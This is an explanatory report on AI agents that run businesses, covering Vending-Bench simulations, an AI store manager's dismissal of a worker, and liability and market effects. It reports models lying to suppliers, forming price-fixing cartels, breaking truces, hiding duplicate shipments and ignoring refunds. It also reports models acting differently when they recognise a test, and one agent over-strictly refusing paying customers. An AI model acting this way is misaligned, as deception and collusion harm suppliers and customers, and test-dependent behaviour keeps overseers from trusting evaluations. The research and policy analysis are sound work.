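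Most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8 were failures of competence, not results of its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty, which honesty can't explain. It did much better when Andon Labs told it to reason less before each step, perhaps because long reasoning fills the context window and forces the software to summarize, and so lose, more of the agent's records. It also bargained poorly, and Opus 4.7 got prices about half as high. Honesty may have contributed to that difference.

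In June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

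### Broken truces

In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* ("Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless' running a vending machine"; Сизов, 2026) describes one episode. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

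In the theory of collusion, a price agreement can last only if the other firms retaliate quickly enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Sol broke the agreement first, and Opus soon matched its price. Sol then asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). After abandoning one deal with Kimi, it did not tell Kimi for a week, TechFeed reports. It also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

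### The September models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four Arena games between them. None of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

All three did lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which saved Opus 5.5 26 percent. The supplier was simulated and could not check the claim, just as the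 simulated customers in El and Zou's sales experiment could not check the models' pitches.

GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

The table shows the average final balance for each of seven models in their solo runs, and what Andon Labs reported about their conduct in those runs and in the Arena.

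| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, colluded in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived suppliers, organized a cartel |
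| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused to collude |

The models with the most honest records had the highest and lowest balances in the table. Lying can increase an agent's profit in a single negotiation, but over a whole year good buying and stocking seem to matter more, and an agent can earn the highest balance without lying.

### What the instructions did

In the simulation, the agent's only objective is its bank balance. The instructions don't mention customers' rights or competition law, so the agent has to supply those limits itself. The models often recognized the limits, but did not always follow them. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. The main problem was therefore that the model gave too little weight to a rule that did not affect its score.

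TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both faced similar complaints, Opus saved only about $108 a run, or roughly 1 percent of what it earned in a solo year. Opus had reasoned that ignoring the complaint emails carried no clear penalty. A human shopkeeper might pay such refunds to avoid a bad review.

Agents in the July runs also faced no penalty from management for cheating. Every complaint sent to the management address received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened. After reading this reply a few times, an agent has good evidence that complaints won't hurt whoever is cheating. Firms can create the same situation by giving an agent a hard profit target and sending complaints about it to an inbox that nobody reads.

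Adding rules helps only if the agent applies them sensibly. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Astra read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. The rule was meant to protect customers from long waits, but these customers got nothing. Astra also expected to lose little by refusing them, because it had already concluded that trading would lose money.

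TechRepublic suggests that firms write limits into an agent's instructions, such as bans on making false claims to suppliers or refusing valid refunds, and require human approval above a set value. It cites a test of AI managers in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model. Such bans had mixed results in experiments with pricing agents, so a firm would still have to check whether its own agent obeys them.

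### Agents that recognize the test

The most serious objection to the simulated results is that the models may have identified the setting as a simulation in which nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". People who are ruthless in a board game don't usually act that way at work. According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from real operations the way people distinguish a video game from life.

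Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better, or just more timidly. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it suspected the simulation would punish it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from its paper. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods, finishing twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result.

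*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment outside business that measured how models' behaviour changes when they are told about a test. The models were given a task with a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a related model, awareness of a test affected a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

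So the simulated rates of misconduct could be too high or too low for real businesses, and the error may differ between models. Tests with real strangers are better evidence, and Qwen's invoices and Neon's birth dates show that agents also misbehave outside games. To get some of the benefits of both methods, Andon Labs has begun copying its real businesses into simulations, which it calls digital clones. An agent in a clone sees the records of an actual shop, and researchers can run the same day many times.

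### Small samples and Andon Labs' interests

Most of these comparisons use very few runs. With only five businesses per model, Claude's lead over Gemini in Make Me a Million-Bench could easily be due to chance. The September finding that no model colluded comes from four Arena games with one set of competitors, and a model that refuses to start a cartel might still join one if a different rival proposed it. The evidence of lying is stronger, because one documented lie is enough to prove that a model can lie, though not how often it does.

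Andon Labs also has a stake in how people read its results. Petersson founded it with Axel Backlund in 2023 to prepare for businesses that AI agents run without human involvement, according to IntuitionLabs, and the 15 businesses ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies. The company benefits if the businesses succeed, because that promotes Pion, but also if the agents misbehave dramatically, because that suggests a need for companies that test for misconduct. The interest in misconduct may affect which quotations the company includes in a blog post, but it seems unlikely to explain why every business on Pion lost money.

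Anthropic also has an interest, and its results for Opus 5 looked quite different. TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The findings can both be true, because Anthropic measured conduct in its standard audits and Andon Labs in a year-long contest for money. The contest is closer to the conditions an agent would face at a firm that plans to give it a profit target and competitors. Unlike Anthropic and Andon Labs, Bottleneck Labs published the full record of each agent's run, so outsiders can check its account line by line.

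## Who is accountable for a delegated decision

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, the AI agent that manages its San Francisco shop, had dismissed a human worker. As far as the company knew, no AI manager had dismissed a person before. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and the worker kept arriving late.

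An Andon Labs employee then told Luna to find the handbook and check whether the worker had followed it, and Luna proposed a warning. The employee replied that the worker had already had several talks about lateness, and asked whether this was really the right person for the job. Luna chose dismissal only after this exchange. Lukas Petersson admitted that the question was leading, according to Nasha Niva's *AI Network First Self-Fires a Person*, which summarizes a *Time* report. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

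The dismissal may well have been fair. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that a colleague who still works in the shop called the worker unreliable. But a small change to the facts would have made the dismissal a serious mistake.

### Who could foresee, prevent and pay

Suppose the worker was late because of medical treatment for a disability and had told Luna so in May, and Luna lost that message as it lost the handbook. The dismissal would then probably be unlawful, because California requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Responsibility could fall on anyone from the agent to the company that built its model:

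| Link | Could it foresee the mistake? | Could it prevent it? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, the agent | Only if it still had the message | By asking the worker first | No, it owns nothing |
| The employee who questioned Luna | Yes, after seeing it lose the handbook | By asking the worker | Very little |
| The managers who approved the dismissal | Yes, if they knew about the handbook | By refusing | The company would pay for them |
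| The board | In general terms | By requiring an independent check of every dismissal | Only if directors broke a duty of their own |
| The vendor of the agent's software | Yes, if it knew that old records drop out | By keeping staff records where the agent can't lose them | Up to any limit in its contract |
| The model developer | Not for this worker | Barely | Yes, but the worker would have to show that the model was at fault |

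The people closest to the decision could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost, but the company has the money. If the company has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to make its staff question the worker first. Suppose an interview with the worker costs $100 in staff time and cuts the chance of an unlawful dismissal from 5 percent to 1 percent, and such a dismissal does $50,000 of harm. The interview prevents $2,000 of harm on average, so a company that must pay for the harm will hold the interview. A company that can leave the loss with the worker saves $100 by skipping it.

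Andon Labs both employs the workers and built the agent, so the worker would have one obvious company to sue. Elsewhere the employer and the vendor are usually separate, and each may blame the other. A vendor can sometimes be liable directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, whose software screens applications, as an agent of the employers that had rejected him.

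The model developer is the hardest to hold accountable. Published accounts disagree about which model Luna used, with The Star naming Claude Opus 4.8 and Stan naming Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs also replayed the situation with other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, which would make it harder to argue that Luna's model was defective.

### The responsibility gap

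The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. When it does harm, blaming either of them would be unjust, and the machine itself cannot bear blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

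Critics such as Deborah Johnson reply that people create any such gap themselves by choosing to release machines they don't understand, and that they remain responsible for that choice. Similarly, a dog owner can't predict every bite but is still responsible for deciding whether to let the dog loose in a playground.

This reply fits the Andon Market case well. According to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, the press had reported by April that Luna made false statements, including about signing leases and ordering products. Anyone who relied on Luna's account of a worker in August therefore had reason to doubt it. Andon Labs' staff also steered the decision, and with so many people responsible, the case is a poor example of Matthias's gap.

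The reply is less convincing when a firm has been careful. Suppose agents at two shops wrongfully dismiss workers in identical cases. One shop tested its agent for months and checked every case, and the other did neither. Both chose to use an agent, but the careful shop deserves much less blame, and perhaps nobody there deserves blame in proportion to the harm. Matthias is right that this can happen. The worker still need not bear the loss, because the law can order a firm to pay without finding it at fault, which is called strict liability.

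Compensation does not settle every question of responsibility, though. A worker who receives $50,000 may still have no explanation of the decision that harmed them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in who deserves blame, who can explain a decision to those it affects, who answers to the public, and who feels obliged to prevent harm.

Some legal claims also depend on what a person knew or intended. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about the price it was already paying for soda. If a firm's agent did this without the firm's knowledge, a supplier suing for fraud might struggle to show that anyone intended to deceive it. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge their actions by objective standards such as reasonable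 care. The supplier would then have to show only that an honest and careful buyer would not have made the false statement.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Blaming the operator, who is often the person who had the least control, protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

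In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the driver who was supposed to supervise the car. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber, which had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always worked.

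A pricing manager who accepts four hundred recommendations in an hour every morning can spend nine seconds on each. Her approval makes her look responsible for a bad price, although automation bias and the workload make it unlikely that she would have caught it.

Headlines about the Andon Market dismissal, by contrast, named the AI as the one that fired the worker, although a person had led it to that answer and others had approved it. A firm could exploit this misplaced focus by letting an agent propose unpopular decisions that its managers already want. In both cases, it helps to ask who had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise.

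### What a board cannot hand over

About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, which makes its company law the most important in the United States. The state's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a corporation's business and requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI agent can advise a board but cannot sit on it.

Directors may still delegate most of the work. The law protects them when they rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, and outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. It describes an outside expert as a "person", so directors who simply asked a language model for a strategy might not have this protection. They would be safer if the finance director checked the model's analysis and presented it to them, because a named officer would then be vouching for it.

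Suppose a model recommends that the clothing chain close its coat business and spend £40 million on a formal-wear rental company. The directors need to know what the plan commits the chain to, which forecasts it depends on, what the alternatives are and how rivals might respond. If nobody at the board meeting can explain these things, the board has not made an informed decision, even if the plan turns out well. The directors don't have to follow every calculation inside the model, just as they wouldn't rebuild a bank's valuation spreadsheet.

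In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for accepting a human recommendation without informing themselves. The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the merger agreement. They were liable even though the sale price was well above the market price of the shares.

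Directors today would rarely have to pay damages for the same carelessness. Delaware responded to the case by letting companies exempt their directors from such damages, and most large companies have done so. To recover money from those directors, shareholders have to prove disloyalty or bad faith, such as deliberately ignoring a known duty. So a board that adopts an AI's strategy without understanding it is probably breaching its duty, but its members may face no penalty beyond losing their seats.

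The duty to monitor is harder to avoid because breaking it counts as bad faith. It comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996, which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors break the duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. These claims usually fail. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Food safety was central to the business, and the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing it.

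For a retailer whose agents set prices and negotiate with suppliers, breaches of competition and consumer law are a comparable risk. Its board should receive regular reports on what the agents did, including complaints and attempted rule breaches. A report that gives only profit would leave out the conduct the board has a duty to oversee. After the fake-accounts scandal, Wells Fargo's directors faced shareholder claims for poor oversight, and insurers paid $240 million to settle them.

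*Caremark* is mainly about illegal conduct. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should pay for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages, because directors are supposed to judge and take business risks. Directors will seldom be liable for a strategy that loses money lawfully, whoever or whatever proposed it.

### Companies run by software

Delaware requires human directors for corporations, but limited liability companies (LLCs) follow looser rules. Their owners, called members, can arrange the management largely as they like in a contract called an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that someone could use this freedom to put a program in control of a company with no people in it:

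1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement requires the company to do whatever the program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company without members.

If a company run by a program survives the loss of its last member, it can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and no human can overrule the program. Many LLC laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, objected that legislators never intended this result and that courts should not read the statutes to allow it.

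Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern that software could control a company but thought it would be dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that such companies would be well suited to crime, because a program can't go to prison and can move its assets to a new company before a court acts. He doubted that governments would stop them, since states and countries compete to attract company registrations.

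A law-abiding company run by a program would have a weaker reason to take care than an ordinary company. For example, a $100 interview might cut the risk of a $50,000 harm by four percentage points, which prevents $2,000 of harm on average. A company with only $1,000 in its account can't lose more than that, so the interview saves it just $40 on average, and a program that maximizes the balance will skip it. Human owners of small companies face the same temptation, but they also have reputations to protect and may face personal claims. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that has to cover the full $50,000 would charge less to a company that holds interviews.

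Andon Market has a conventional structure. Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease and formally employs its workers. Fortune describes their pay as guaranteed and their legal protections as full. If Luna ruined the business, the landlord and the staff could sue Andon Labs, which is run by people.

### Claims by customers and other outsiders

The best-known case about a firm's responsibility for what its software tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for its cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused him the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it described as "a remarkable submission". It ordered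 the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees.

The decision did not make Air Canada automatically liable for every error. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, explains that Moffatt had to prove negligence, and that the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. A firm that could show careful training and testing might win a similar case. Sookman also notes a report that the chatbot did not use AI. The case also has little weight as precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially.

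Contract law can be stricter, because a firm has to keep a binding promise however careful it was in making it. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held State Farm to an insurance policy its computer had renewed. A software agent that commits a firm to a purchase is therefore less legally novel than it may seem.

California has since barred the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts notes that the law, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026.

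AB 316 stops a firm from arguing that its AI agent acted on its own, but the law changes less than it appears to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that defence had succeeded. People who sue must still prove every part of their claim. Two business groups had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about what their AI did, but the final text lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A firm can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That is the premise of Matthias's argument, and AB 316 leaves courts to decide when it is true.

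Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for some kinds of harm without showing that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive covers software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. In most countries, manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

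The directive will do little for people harmed by most strategic decisions, because the harm is mainly financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A shopper who overpays because of a pricing agent has no claim under the directive, and neither does a firm whose agent ruins it. A worker dismissed on an agent's advice could not use the directive to recover lost wages, but might be able to claim for medically recognized psychological harm.

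The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but some will probably be late. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on the older law.

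The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused a harm involving AI. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules. A Green member who supports them compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which no one would call innovative.

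In the United States, two Senate bills from 2025 would move AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs or missing warnings. It would also limit developers' power to shift liability by contract. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical details about those systems. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

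The RISE Act makes some sense if the professional can catch the system's mistakes. If she can't, because she has only nine seconds to check its output or lacks the necessary information, the law would put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for mistakes she couldn't catch.

### Records and decision rights

The published accounts of the Andon Market dismissal conflict on points an investigator would need to establish, including which model Luna used. Stan reports that Luna had issued warnings for months and arranged extra training, while Nasha Niva reports that employees described a lenient boss who told them not to worry. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna informed the worker, while Pirate Wires reports that Luna left that conversation to a human. Andon Labs presumably has logs that would settle these points.

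A useful record therefore has to include more than the final recommendation. For a dismissal, it should give the exact model and instructions, the documents in the agent's context window, and everything people told it. In Luna's case the first answer matters most, because Luna proposed a warning before the leading question and dismissal after it. A file with only the last message would make the decision look like Luna's own. The record should also name the person who approved the decision and what that person checked independently. An agent's stated reasons are worth keeping, but the pricing experiments showed that they may not explain why it acted.

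Firms have a reason to keep fewer records, because a court can order them to hand over their logs. Voluntary record-keeping is therefore unreliable in the cases where it matters most. Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years.

Decision rights determine which choices the agent may make alone. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, Luna approved orders and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone, and consulted "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. This relies on the agent noticing when it needs help. Luna reported a broken checkout tool immediately, but it could not report a handbook it no longer remembered. It would be safer to assign decisions according to their stakes, so that every dismissal of an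 employee goes to a person even when the agent is confident.

Duet describes the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do, in which contexts and under what conditions, and who oversees it. Each deployment has its own profile, so the same agent might order stock freely in one shop and need approval in another. Several agents working together count as one system, which stops a firm from splitting a forbidden task among them. The firm can widen the permissions as the agent proves reliable, or withdraw them.

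The person who approves decisions must also be able to reject them in practice. She needs to be able to delay a dismissal, speak to the worker and say no without missing a target of her own. If the firm gives her four hundred approvals an hour, the executive who set that workload should answer for the errors she misses. The firm can test whether she can realistically catch them by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to her queue and stopping them before they take effect. If she approves most of them, the firm needs to give her more time or better information, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

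## What happens to markets when many firms delegate

Good records and a reviewer with time to reject bad decisions help a firm catch its own agent's mistakes. They help much less when each firm's software works as its owner intended but the interaction between them causes harm. Employers that rely on the same tool can all overlook the same good candidate. Trading programs can react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. When agents bargain on people's behalf, people with weaker agents can lose money on every deal without finding out.

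### A more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off

A monoculture forms when many firms rely on the same model, data or vendor. When firms share rental software or a language model, the main concern is high prices, but monoculture can also make their decisions worse. The usual worry is about shocks: if every lender uses one credit model and the economy changes, they all misjudge borrowers at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared tool can also do harm in normal times, even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

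In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Separate evaluators make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 52.7 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 54.7 percent of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 1.75 for the evaluators and 1.86 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

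| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 61.5 | 59.7 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then gets 59.7, less than the 60.1 each would get if both used their own evaluators.

Sharing the algorithm raises the value of the first hire from 67.7 to 69.5 but lowers the value of the second from 52.5 to 50. The second value falls because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the algorithm's list, which may be wrong, instead of getting a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates from its own evaluator.

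The loss in this example is only 0.6 percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 56 percent of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small: about 4 percent in one, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another. They prove that such a loss is possible under the Mallows model whatever the candidates are worth. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The paradox therefore matters most when the shared tool is only slightly better than what firms already have.

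*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm picks the tool that suits it best, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and tools. If earlier firms have already hired people who make up half the value of the best arrangement, the total is at least half the best possible. Otherwise, at least half of that value is in people who are still available, and the firm that would hire each of them under the best arrangement could have hired that person, or someone at least as good on average, by switching tools. Since no firm wants to switch, the people the firms did hire must be worth at least that much.

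The guarantee of half is weak, but it covers the worst case. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every tool ranks any two candidates correctly more often than not. A tool with a systematic bias can violate the second assumption, which can make the loss much larger.

Both papers measure the value of the people hired but not what happens to the applicants who are rejected. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five reject her about 0.2 percent of the time. If they all use the same tool, that rises to 30 percent.

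### Whether different models make different mistakes

Employers could avoid this by buying from different vendors, but only if the vendors' models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

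*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three sensible forecasters each give a merger a 10 percent chance and it goes ahead, all three are wrong by 90 percentage points in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. The multiple-choice result is better evidence of shared faults, though people can also be drawn to the same tempting wrong answer.

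Firms might still use the same advice differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that share an algorithm for finding promising compounds. Only one firm can patent a compound, so the firms have good reason to pursue different ones. Language models may be bad at diverging in this way. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments with coordination games in which models kept making similar choices even when different choices brought higher rewards, while people learned to differ. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, the agents largely agreed on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices.

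### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

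Such a program would sell 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 changed hands, and 7,200 in the minute after 80,000 did. High volume can mean that many people want to buy, but it can also mean that fast traders are passing the same contracts among themselves, and the program could not distinguish the two. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

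Within 13 minutes the contract had fallen 5.1 percent and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. But many individual shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling their own holdings into the last remaining buy orders.

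Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 looks similar but had a different cause. Knight, a broker, handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old feature, so on the eighth server the switch turned that feature back on. The feature no longer registered when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and had not tested the feature again.

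That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. One account that accumulated unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop the orders.

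Knight's server would have malfunctioned in the same way if every other trader had been human. A second technician or an automatic limit could have prevented the loss. The SEC already required brokers to have such controls, and their chief executives to certify them. Knight's trades affected outsiders too, and helped move 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, but the source was always Knight's own errors. The official account of the flash crash identifies no comparable malfunction. The selling program followed a badly chosen rule, but its large sale became a collapse only because many other traders reacted to it.

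### AI traders that hold back

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that learn by trial and error. Suppose several traders privately know that a share priced at £10 is worth £12. If they compete to buy it, they quickly push the price towards £12 and earn little. If they all buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each earns more, mostly at the expense of traders who don't know this.

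The simulated traders learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. Dou and colleagues identify two possible causes. Traders may learn to retaliate when a price movement suggests that someone has bought too much. Or they may share a learning bias, in which a few unlucky losses permanently discourage each of them from trading aggressively. In both cases, prices reveal less of what informed traders know, which matters to firms that use share prices to decide where to invest. Researchers have proposed the same two explanations for high prices among Q-learning sellers.

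Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the Wharton paper uses variants of "collusion" 322 times for behaviour that involves no agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, but the choice of word doesn't change how much money other traders lose. A better reason for caution is that the paper's result comes from simulated markets.

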